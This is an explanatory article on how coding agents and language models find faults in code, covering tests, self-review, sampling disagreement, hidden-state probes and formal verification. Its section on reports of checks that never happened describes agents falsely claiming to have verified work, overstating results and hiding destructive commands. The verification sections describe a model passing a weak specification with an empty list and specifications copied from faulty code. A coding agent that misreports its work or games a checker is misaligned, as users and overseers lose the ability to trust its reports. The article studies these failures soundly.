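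Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, received a prompt containing the problem and the faulty program. In one setting they were told that the program was faulty, and in the other they had to decide whether it was. A test counted as exposing the fault only if its input was valid, the faulty program failed it and an accepted human solution passed it.

| Stage | Average success |
|---|---|
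| Told of a fault: wrote a valid input | 86.4% |
| Told of a fault: also gave the right expected output | 78.1% |
| Told of a fault: wrote a complete test that exposed it | 61.3% |
| Not told: judged that the program was faulty | 71.4% |
| Not told: judged correctly and wrote an exposing test | 49.9% |

When models were not told about the faults, misjudging the program accounted for more than half of all failures. Success rates fell less for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 exposed 79.8 percent of the faults when told about them and 75.1 percent when it had to notice them first. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged almost as many programs correctly as Opus did, but its success rate fell from 68.8 to 48.0 percent when it was not told about the faults.

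Once the models had an input that exposed the fault, they rarely had trouble working out the right answer. Finding that input was harder, and Bansal and colleagues call this the main bottleneck. However, their chart of cumulative success shows a larger drop at the repair step, with 21.2 points lost between exposing tests and repaired programs, compared with 14.7 between valid tests and exposing inputs.

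Tests didn't help with the repairs on average. Models that knew only that a fault existed fixed 47.6 percent of the programs. They fixed 45.9 percent when they also received a test they had written earlier, and 41.6 percent when they had to write a new test first. Many of these tests didn't expose the fault, so they could mislead the model. But even when both kinds of test were valid, models fixed 64.2 percent of the programs with a new test, 57.8 percent with an earlier one and 63.9 percent with none.

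These repair rates are less certain than the rest. Each experiment ran only once. The rates for individual models are also all multiples of half a percentage point, which is impossible with 173 programs, so these rates probably come from a different version of the benchmark.

### Rejecting correct code

The judging scores, by contrast, are all whole numbers of cases out of 173, so they seem to cover only the faulty programs. If so, a model that called every program faulty would have scored 100 percent.

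False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose that 3 in 100 programs are faulty, and that a model flags 71 percent of the faulty programs and 10 percent of the correct ones (the 10 percent is an assumed figure). It will flag about 12 programs, of which only 2 are faulty. About five in six flags will be false, and a model that tries to repair every flagged program will mostly edit correct code.

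*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on more than 700 short tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. The models were asked whether the code met the requirement, and they often rejected correct code. They did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program, perhaps because such a prompt implies that there is something to correct.

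Some of those rejections may have been justified, because one of the three sources was HumanEval, and some of its reference solutions contain errors. Jin and Chen suggest checking a rejection by running the model's corrected version and the original on the same tests. If the correction doesn't make any failing test pass, it isn't evidence of a fault.

### General and specific questions

The errors a model finds in its own code also depend on what it is asked. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* had five models write code for ten common tasks in which a subtle mistake can cause a failure in live use. The models then reviewed their own code, in more than 3,000 trials overall. They caught the critical fault about 13 percent of the time when asked for a general review, but when asked about the specific situation that causes the failure, they explained it every time.

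One task was to repeat a failed request to another company's server after waiting one second, then two, then four. If the server fails briefly, thousands of programs with identical waiting times will try again together and overwhelm it. The usual remedy is to randomize each wait. In a general review, models caught this fault in 4 to 63 percent of trials, depending on the model. When asked what would happen with 1,000 simultaneous users, every model described the problem and recommended the remedy.

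Another task was a scheduler that starts jobs at set times. If a company runs two copies of its service, as many do, each copy starts every job and a customer may pay twice. Four of the models never mentioned this problem in a general review, and the fifth mentioned it in 8 percent of trials. In a third task, the code loaded a whole database table into memory, but a review praised it for handling one row at a time.

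This is one author's test, published in a newsletter without peer review. The specific questions also revealed much of the answer, since a programmer who asks about 1,000 simultaneous users already suspects where the fault is. The author doesn't report asking the same questions about sound code, so the models might have described a failure there too. Some of the faults arguably violated only unstated requirements, since a scheduler that runs each job once is correct for a company that runs a single copy of the service.

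The closest academic counterpart to the newsletter's test is a preprint, *Broken by Default* (2026). It used 89 programs written by language models, in each of which an automatic prover had confirmed a security vulnerability. It asked each model to review its own code for security problems, without identifying the specific vulnerability. The models identified 70 of the 89 programs (78.7 percent) as vulnerable. This supports the newsletter's claim that models often fail to apply what they know when writing code. As in the newsletter's test, all the programs were faulty, so the result doesn't show how often the models would have raised a false alarm.

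A company can use this by asking a model a fixed list of specific questions after each change, though the list covers only the kinds of failure someone has already thought of.

### Writing, testing and revising

A coding agent can run tests and revise its program until they pass, instead of relying only on reading the code. This process reveals only the faults that the tests cover. On SpecBench, even long searches of this kind didn't reliably eliminate the difference between scores on visible and hidden tests.

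An agent can write additional tests, but it's unclear how much this helps. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8 percent of tasks and created new test files on 2.4 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4 percent and created them on 97.6 percent.

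Different models may differ for many reasons, so they also changed the instructions for four models.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359, before and after | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 before, 366 after | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 before, 304 after | −49.0% |
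| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 before, 291 after | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved tasks was statistically significant, though a real loss of several points for Kimi would also fit the data. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests and try out short commands, so the experiment doesn't show that testing is useless.

The new files contained about five times as many statements that print a value as statements that check one, so many of the files weren't tests in the strict sense. A printed value exposes a fault only if the model notices that it is wrong.

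Raghavendra and colleagues measured test quality in SWE Atlas by running agents' tests on deliberately broken code. Better models wrote fewer tests but caught more of the faults. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), giving agents a small set of relevant existing tests from the project helped one agent solve 186 issues instead of 170 and another solve 351 instead of 325. It also reduced the cost and the number of steps.

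### Repairing or starting again

When a program fails, the agent can revise it or discard it and write a new one. Let r be the chance that a revision succeeds and c_r its cost, and let q and c_q be the same quantities for a new program. Revising is the better use of money if

$$\frac{r}{c_r} > \frac{q}{c_q}$$

A revision that uses 600 tokens and succeeds 20 percent of the time takes slightly fewer tokens per success, on average, than a new program that uses 1,000 tokens and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Revising a nearly correct program has the advantage that most of the work is already done. But if the model misunderstood the problem, the old program may lead it to repeat the mistake.

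*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five successive revisions with five independent programs on HumanEval. Revision used 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens, and for the three stronger of the four models it solved at least as many problems. The revisions used temperature 0 and the independent programs used 0.8, which may explain some of the difference.

Small models can do better by starting over than by revising their code. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), new attempts without feedback outperformed revision at the same budget, and feedback made the smallest models' results worse. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), running the code and revising it raised the HumanEval score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 46.7 to 57.3 percent. This does not necessarily contradict the first result, because the comparison was with a single attempt, and a second attempt without feedback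 would also have solved some of the failed problems.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) points out that the case for revision assumes that seeing the failed code again helps, that test results help further, and that both together beat a new attempt at the same cost. Each of these assumptions can be false independently of the others. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that repeated revision can do worse than new attempts on competition problems, where the hard part is often understanding the problem.

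### When programs disagree

Writing several programs and comparing their outputs can also reveal errors when there are no tests. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) defines incoherence as the chance that two programs written independently for the same task give different outputs for a randomly chosen input.

Incoherence sets a lower limit on the error rate. Let A and B be the two programs, X the input and f(X) the correct output. If A(X) and B(X) differ, they can't both equal f(X), so at least one program is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. Both programs come from the same model and task, so each has the same error rate E. If I is the incoherence, then

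$$I = P(A(X) \neq B(X)) \le P(A(X) \neq f(X)) + P(B(X) \neq f(X)) = 2E$$

and therefore E ≥ I/2. If two programs disagree on 30 percent of inputs, the average error rate is at least 15 percent.

The limit applies in only one direction. Suppose a model writes some of its bill-splitting programs correctly and the rest with the fault that overcharges the last person. The numbers below are for a bill of 1,000 cents split among 7 people.

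| True error rate | Incoherence | Lower limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model that is usually right can have the same incoherence as one that is usually wrong. If all the programs share a fault, as Claude's five patches for the Astropy bug did, they agree with each other and the method does not detect it.

Detecting an error is also easier than choosing the right program. If 90 percent of the programs have the same fault, a sample of ten will contain at least one correct program about 65 percent of the time. Disagreement among the ten then reveals a problem, but a majority vote would choose the faulty version.

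Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models from 2025 and earlier on HumanEval and MBPP. They generated ten programs per task and ran them on about 1,000 inputs. The programs disagreed on 69 percent of the MBPP tasks and 66 percent of the HumanEval tasks where comparison with a reference solution revealed an error. Agreement made errors less likely but did not rule them out. On MBPP, the average error rate was 30 percent over all tasks and 19 percent on tasks where the programs never disagreed. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 11 and 5 percent.

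Generating more programs per task reveals more errors, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40 percent of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72 percent and fifty detected 81 percent. The cost per task rose from about 0.4 cents for two programs to 2 cents for ten and 10 cents for fifty. MBPP programs are very short, and fifty attempts at a ProgramBench task would cost far more.

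The researchers also state that the method never produces a false alarm, but that holds only if each input has exactly one correct output. Two correct bill-splitting programs can disagree about who pays the odd cent if the task doesn't specify it.

Finding an error that all the samples share takes an outside check, such as a test written by someone who knows the right answer or a proof that the program meets a formal specification.

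### Signals inside the model

Another approach is to look for signs of an error in the model's internal calculations. The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to its own code, but probable code isn't necessarily correct. A user can also ask the model how confident it is, though its stated confidence often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to read correctness from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They gave four open models pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one faulty, and subtracted one program's hidden state from the other's. They used a standard statistical method to find the direction in which these differences varied most, and scored new programs by their position along it.

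They tested the scores by having each model pick the correct program out of four. The table gives the range across the four models, using scores fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark.

| Method of choosing | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the code | 21–37% | 5–6% |
| Stated confidence, better of two versions | 7–41% | 25–41% |
| Hidden states | 41–61% | 50–56% |

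The hidden-state score's gain over probability is large, but the test may exaggerate it. The correct programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions, while the faulty ones were failed attempts by language models. Models may assign higher probability to code written by other models, which would explain why choosing by probability did much worse than chance on BigCodeBench. The hidden-state score may also partly reflect who wrote the code rather than whether it works.

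The gains were smaller in a second experiment, which avoids much of this problem because each model ranked programs it had generated itself. On BigCodeBench, the best version of the method solved 51 percent more tasks than the model's direct answers did, but choosing a sample at random solved 32.5 percent more than they did. Judging by these averages, the ranking itself added only about 14 percent. On HumanEval, the best version improved on direct answers by 21.3 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for an existing ranking method.

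The signal also transferred poorly. When the researchers fitted it on beginners' problems and tested it on BigCodeBench, accuracy fell to between 26 and 48 percent. With artificial training examples, one model scored 12 percent. The four models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method also requires access to hidden states, which companies don't usually give to users of their largest models. Its main attraction is that it can rank programs without running them.

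### Reports of checks that never happened

An agent can also tell its user that it has checked a program when it hasn't. Snorkel AI's *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks* describes a task about software dependencies in which Claude Fable 5.1 ended by claiming that it had rechecked its output against the specification, naming five specific areas. It hadn't, and the same thing happened in every attempt at the task.

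Near misses like those were common. When Fable 5.1 finished a task but failed it, its program had passed a median of 94 percent of the tests. The model succeeded most often on debugging (87 percent), where something could reveal its mistakes, and least often on managing builds and dependencies (18 percent), where nothing reveals a mistake until the final grading. These results come from Snorkel AI's own tasks, which are not public, and some categories contain only a few. The company also has a commercial interest in showing weaknesses that better data could fix.

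Independent studies suggest that agents seldom claim to have run a check when they have not. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs and counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing about it. Most agents did none of these. Gemini CLI did at least one of them in five of its 18 runs, and Claude Code in two. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found unsupported claims of verification in 22 of 510 runs under one set-up and 32 of 510 under another, or 4 to 6 percent, although an AI assistant made those judgements.

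Coding agents overstate what they have achieved far more often than they misreport the result of a check. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved and 6 percent misreported the result of a check. That set includes only claims that users noticed, so the shares may differ for claims that nobody challenged.

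In many of these cases the agent had done real work and run real tests. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for was still missing. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the main program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it.

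*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found the same pattern in missed requirements. In 184 of the cases it examined, the agent claimed success after its last test run passed. In 93 of these, the agent had run the project's own test suite, and in the rest it had relied on its own script or a few selected tests. The tests did pass, but they didn't cover the missing requirement.

Models' admissions of failure seem more dependable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A user with little time can therefore concentrate on checking the reports that claim success.

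A second model can do some of that checking if it has the full record of the agent's commands. Yang, He and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find any unfaithful claims in a report, and it found 60 percent of those that people had marked. With instructions based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had catalogued, it found 87 percent, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 79 to 91 percent. As with the reviews of code, asking specific questions caught more errors than asking a general one, and here the researchers also counted false alarms.

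## Machine-checked proof of correctness

Tests, repeated runs and reviews can miss a fault because they cover only some inputs or depend on a reviewer noticing the problem. Formal verification can cover every input. A computer checks a proof that a program satisfies a specification written in logic, and accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

### From a test to a proof

Suppose that the bill-splitting function receives a bill of b cents and a number of people n, and returns a list of m shares, s₁ to s_m. Its specification in logic could be:

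$$\text{if } b \ge 0 \text{ and } n \ge 1, \text{ then } m = n, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i = b \quad \text{and} \quad |s_i - s_j| \le 1 \text{ for all } i, j$$

Programmers call the conditions on the inputs the precondition and the conditions on the result the postcondition.

The correct version of the function divides b by n to get a quotient q and a remainder r, so b = qn + r and r is less than n. It charges r people q + 1 cents and the other n − r people q cents. The shares add up to r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = qn + r = b. Every share is either q or q + 1, so no two differ by more than one cent. Unlike a test with 100 cents and 3 people, this argument covers every bill and every group size.

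The faulty version gives the last person all r leftover cents. A proof would have to show that r is never more than 1, which is false for seven people and 1,000 cents. No valid proof exists, so the checker will reject every attempt.

A proof covers only what the specification describes. With the precondition n ≥ 1, the function may do anything for zero people, unless another clause requires an error. The specification also needs the clause m = n, which none of the three numbered requirements in the original example states. Without it, a function could return a single share equal to the whole bill. That share adds up to the bill and has no other share to differ from, so the checker would accept a proof that the function is correct.

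Someone also has to write the proof. In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code, the author adds hints to the program and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. A common hint is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. If the bill function assigns the leftover cents one by one, a suitable invariant is that after k cents have been assigned, k people owe q + 1 and the others owe q. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, the author builds the proof with commands called tactics, and Lean checks the result.

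### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests how often language models can write a program and its proof together. The paper introduced the word "vericoding" for this, in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from a request in ordinary language. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some come from earlier verification benchmarks, and others are formal versions of ordinary programming problems, including HumanEval's.

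The model receives a file that contains the specification and leaves gaps for the program and the proof. It fills the gaps, and the checker accepts the file or returns error messages. The model usually has five tries. It can't change the specification, and a separate script rejects known tricks, such as Lean's "sorry" command, which marks a proof as unfinished, though the checker still accepts the file.

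| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The last column gives the rates from Bursuc and colleagues' abstract. Like pass@k, these rates count a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, but the checker can identify which attempt succeeded, at least with respect to the written specification. A company could therefore run all nine models and keep whichever program comes with a valid proof.

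A correct program without a complete proof counts as a failure, so the failures don't show that the programs were wrong. Bursuc and colleagues found that models easily wrote programs but struggled with the proofs. Adding a plain-language description to the formal specification didn't help significantly on the one set of tasks where the researchers tried it.

### A proved program that returns nothing

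One Lean task, LC0033, was meant to require a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. For an input list L and an output list R, its specification has two conditions:

$$\text{for every } x: \quad x \in R \iff \big(x \in L \ \text{ and } \ x \text{ occurs exactly once in } R\big)$$

$$R \text{ is in ascending order}$$

A model wrote a function that returns an empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. The steps are as follows:

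1. An empty list has no members, so "x ∈ R" is false for every x.
2. Every x occurs zero times in an empty list, so "x occurs exactly once in R" is also false.
3. The whole bracket is therefore false, even if x is in L.
4. The double arrow requires its two sides to be both true or both false. Both are false, so the first condition holds.
5. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the second condition holds.

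The double arrow mistakenly combines two requirements that should be separate. Read from right to left, the first condition requires x to be in R if x is in L and occurs once in R. That is always true, because anything that occurs in R is in R. Nothing requires an item from L to appear in the output.

According to a comment in the task file, the input 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123 should become 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. But the specification accepts any selection of the input's six different values in ascending order, so it allows 2⁶ = 64 outputs, only one of which is right.

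A corrected version separates the demands:

$$\text{for every } x: \quad x \in R \iff x \in L$$

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } R: \quad x \text{ occurs exactly once in } R$$

$$R \text{ is in ascending order}$$

If L contains 5 and R is empty, the left side of the first line is false and the right side is true, so the specification now rejects the empty list. It accepts exactly one output for each input.

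The model's answer met the terms of the task. Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from the models, and the file didn't describe what the function was for. Running the single example from the comment would have exposed the problem, so tests are worth running even when there is a proof.

Cases like LC0033 were fairly common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source. Among these, about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language, so roughly a quarter of the proofs concerned a different problem from the one intended. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran part of the benchmark with newer models, keeping three of the Lean sources and excluding the rest because of their specifications.

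### Results since 2025

Models were already improving quickly when the benchmark appeared. On DafnyBench, an older benchmark, the best success rate for a single model rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in 2025. DafnyBench provides the program, and the model only restores missing hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that DafnyBench therefore doesn't fully test vericoding.

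*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026) reports that its agent, using Claude Opus 5 and up to eight attempts per task, solved all 100 tasks in a subset of VeriSoftBench, a software verification benchmark, in Lean for $111. Four of the solutions relied on axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) that a stricter rule disallows, so the score under that rule was 96.

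These tasks differ from those of Bursuc and colleagues, so the 100 percent result isn't directly comparable to their 27 percent. Part of the improvement also comes from the harness. The models in 2025 had no tools and received the checker's output only a few times per task. In the 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in one harness and 67 to 70 in another. Still, 27 percent is no longer a reasonable estimate of what the best agents can prove in Lean, at least when someone else supplies the specification.

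### Specifications written by models

Few programmers can write specifications in logic, so an obvious next step is to let a model write those too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such specifications match what people asked for. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 competition problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They gave three models a problem's description and one program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification in ACSL, a logical language for C. A tool called Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

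With a faithful specification, the proof should succeed if the program is correct and fail if it isn't. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications for the faulty programs by turning them into checks that run alongside the program and trying up to 40 of the competition's test cases on each.

| Specification for a faulty program | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and faithful to the description | 222 (24.6%) | 235 (26.0%) | 219 (24.3%) |
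| Program rejected, but description misstated | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Program accepted, because the specification followed its faulty behaviour | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Program accepted, because the specification was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Valid but not classifiable | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a valid and faithful specification. For GPT-5.5 the true share may be higher, because its specifications were often too complex for the automatic method. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method found 7. The models also ran with their written reasoning switched off, which may have lowered all the scores.

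In the most serious cases, Frama-C accepted a faulty program. GPT-5.5 produced 33 of these cases and 126 proofs for correct programs, so about one in five of its proved programs was wrong. For GPT-5.4-mini, more than half were wrong. These shares are high partly because the benchmark contains almost two faulty programs for every correct one. If only 3 in 100 programs were faulty and GPT-5.5's rates stayed the same, about 0.4 percent of its proved programs would be wrong.

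Most of the accepted faulty programs had specifications that described what the program did instead of what the problem required. A model might write such a specification because it can be easier to prove, as happened with one of the correct programs. This program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure. The figure of order 1 is a single cell, and each later figure adds all the cells that share a side with the previous one. The program computes the count for order n as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem description, it defined the figure step by step, as the problem does, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the definition and the formula always agree.

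The copied specification was easy to prove because it only repeated the program. A copy of a wrong formula would have been just as easy to prove. Across the three models, Frama-C proved 23 percent of the correct programs when the model saw only the code and 18 percent when it also saw the description. A high rate of successful proofs can therefore mean that the specifications check very little.

Feedback from the checker has the same weakness. When a more elaborate method let models revise their specifications, the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification rose from 25 to 29 percent on average, but for GPT-5.5 it peaked after the first revision and then fell. A failed proof can mean that either the specification or the program is wrong, and a model that assumes the specification is at fault may change a good specification to fit a faulty program.

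Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons through the program in ordinary language and gives a verdict without a proof. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of faulty programs rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. HoarePrompt averaged 0.79, and the best formal method 0.27. The comparison is too harsh on the formal method, because it counted rejecting a faulty program as an error if the specification was unfaithful. If only the verdict counts, the formal method scores about 0.61 with GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark. HoarePrompt still did much better with the same model, at 0.91, mainly because the formal method proved only a quarter of the correct programs.

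### When people state the contract

A function's precondition and postcondition together form its contract. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts in ordinary language with contracts in logic. VeriFast verifies programs that manage their own memory, as C programs do. For each of 303 C functions, three models received the code and a contract in one of three forms and had to add everything else VeriFast needed for a proof.

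VeriFast accepted 31.4 percent of the 2,727 results. It accepted 24.6 percent when the contract was in ordinary language and 39.9 percent when the contract was in logic and as complete as possible. The rate was only about 11 percent for functions with loops and 12 percent for functions that run several tasks at once. The models tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) are older, so the best current ones would probably do better.

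The type of contract also affected what the models tried to prove. The contract was weaker than the description in 114 of the 909 results when it was given in ordinary language, but in only 2 of 1,818 when it was given in logic. A person who writes the contract in logic therefore removes most of this risk, although the models also changed what the code itself did in 9 percent of all results.

Most failed proofs came from the kind of problem that a checker can report and an agent can fix, rather than from misunderstandings of the program. Fan and colleagues repaired 354 failed functions by hand and found 1,652 errors. Of these, 71 percent were missing or unsuitable hints, 23 percent were errors of syntax or type, and only 6 percent were errors of logic.

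### Assertions inside a program

Where a full proof is too difficult, a programmer can still put parts of the specification into the program as assertions, which are conditions the computer checks each time it reaches a certain line. Suppose a program that merges overlapping time intervals must first sort them by starting time, but sorts them by finishing time instead. An assertion after the sorting step that the starting times are in order will fail for the intervals 10–20 and 1–100, showing that the error is in the sorting step.

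In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) trained three open models to write such assertions. They built the training examples from correct programs and versions of them with one faulty line. They kept an example only if its assertions held on every run of the correct program and each exposed at least 90 percent of the relevant faulty versions. Assertions written to match a program's mistakes would have failed this test.

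The table shows scores on new problems before and after training. Correctness measures how reliably assertions hold when a correct program runs. Completeness is the share of relevant faulty versions of the program that the assertions expose.

| Model | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.68 |

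Training made the assertions far better at exposing faults, but even the largest model's assertions often failed on correct programs. The practical benefits were smaller. When the 32B model judged whether programs were correct, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.73, so it did about as well as HoarePrompt with about one forty-fifth as many tokens. Its success rate at repairing faulty programs on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 28.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

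Unlike a proof, an assertion covers only the inputs that someone runs. But it can remain in the finished program and stop execution when a condition fails. In the bill function, an assertion comparing the largest and smallest shares would stop the program on the seven-person bill before anyone overpaid.

### What remains between the specification and the intention

If a proof checker is sound and the axioms are true, any program whose correctness proof it accepts meets every requirement in its formal specification, on every input the specification covers. Measured against that specification, such programs have a partial pass rate and a full resolution rate of 100 percent.

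But the formula pⁿ now applies to the specification, since its author has to state every requirement correctly. The proof can't show which requirement is wrong or missing, such as the restaurant's unwritten custom about the odd cent.

Advocates of verification reasonably reply that a person would have to review only the specification, which can be much shorter than the program. The three lines that correct LC0033 are enough to check any sorting program that removes duplicates, however long and complicated. They also stay the same when an agent rewrites the program to make it faster, so one careful review can serve many versions. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications.

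A verified program can contain more specification than code, but a reviewer doesn't have to read all of it. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a function that adds an item to the end of a list has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of supporting specification. The reviewer must read the contract and the definitions it uses, but can skip most of the 34 lines because they only help VeriFast find the proof, and a mistake in them makes the proof fail.

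Short contracts can still be misleading. The contract in this example requires only that the function receive and return a list without loops, so a function that returned the original list unchanged would satisfy it. The specification of LC0033 was also short, and it still passed a published benchmark's quality checks.

A reviewer can guard against such mistakes by testing the specification. It should accept a known right answer and reject several wrong ones, such as an empty list, an unsorted list and a list with one item missing. The reviewer can also run the original tests on a program after proving it correct, as *AxDafny* (2026) does with programs for competition problems. A failed test points to a fault in the specification or in the translation of the program.

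The reply works less well for large applications. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. A shopping site has discounts, refunds, tax rules and page layouts, few of which can be described as briefly as "sorted, without duplicates". A verified core also has to exchange data with unverified databases and libraries.

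Program size also limits machine-checked proof. Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. Imperial College London puts several well-known projects that use Lean for verification at tens of thousands of lines. It puts the largest Lean project, the language's own compiler, at 150,000 to 200,000 lines, which is less than half the size of the average codebase in SWE-bench.

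Verification used to take a great deal of expert time. According to Fan and colleagues, the proof for the system that controls access to Amazon's cloud services took four expert person-years. Models are making proofs much cheaper. Bursuc and colleagues spent about $25,000 on some 55,000 combinations of task and model, or roughly 45 cents each, and the Lean agent with Opus 5 cost about $1.11 per task. The work of deciding what a program should do, and of stating it exactly, has probably decreased much less.

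A company can reduce that cost by proving only one important property. VeriFast's users have done this for a Linux device driver and smart card software, proving the absence of errors such as division by zero and illegal memory access. Such a property is the same for almost every program, so people can state it without working out what a customer wants. The driver could still do the wrong thing, but not by reading memory it isn't allowed to access.
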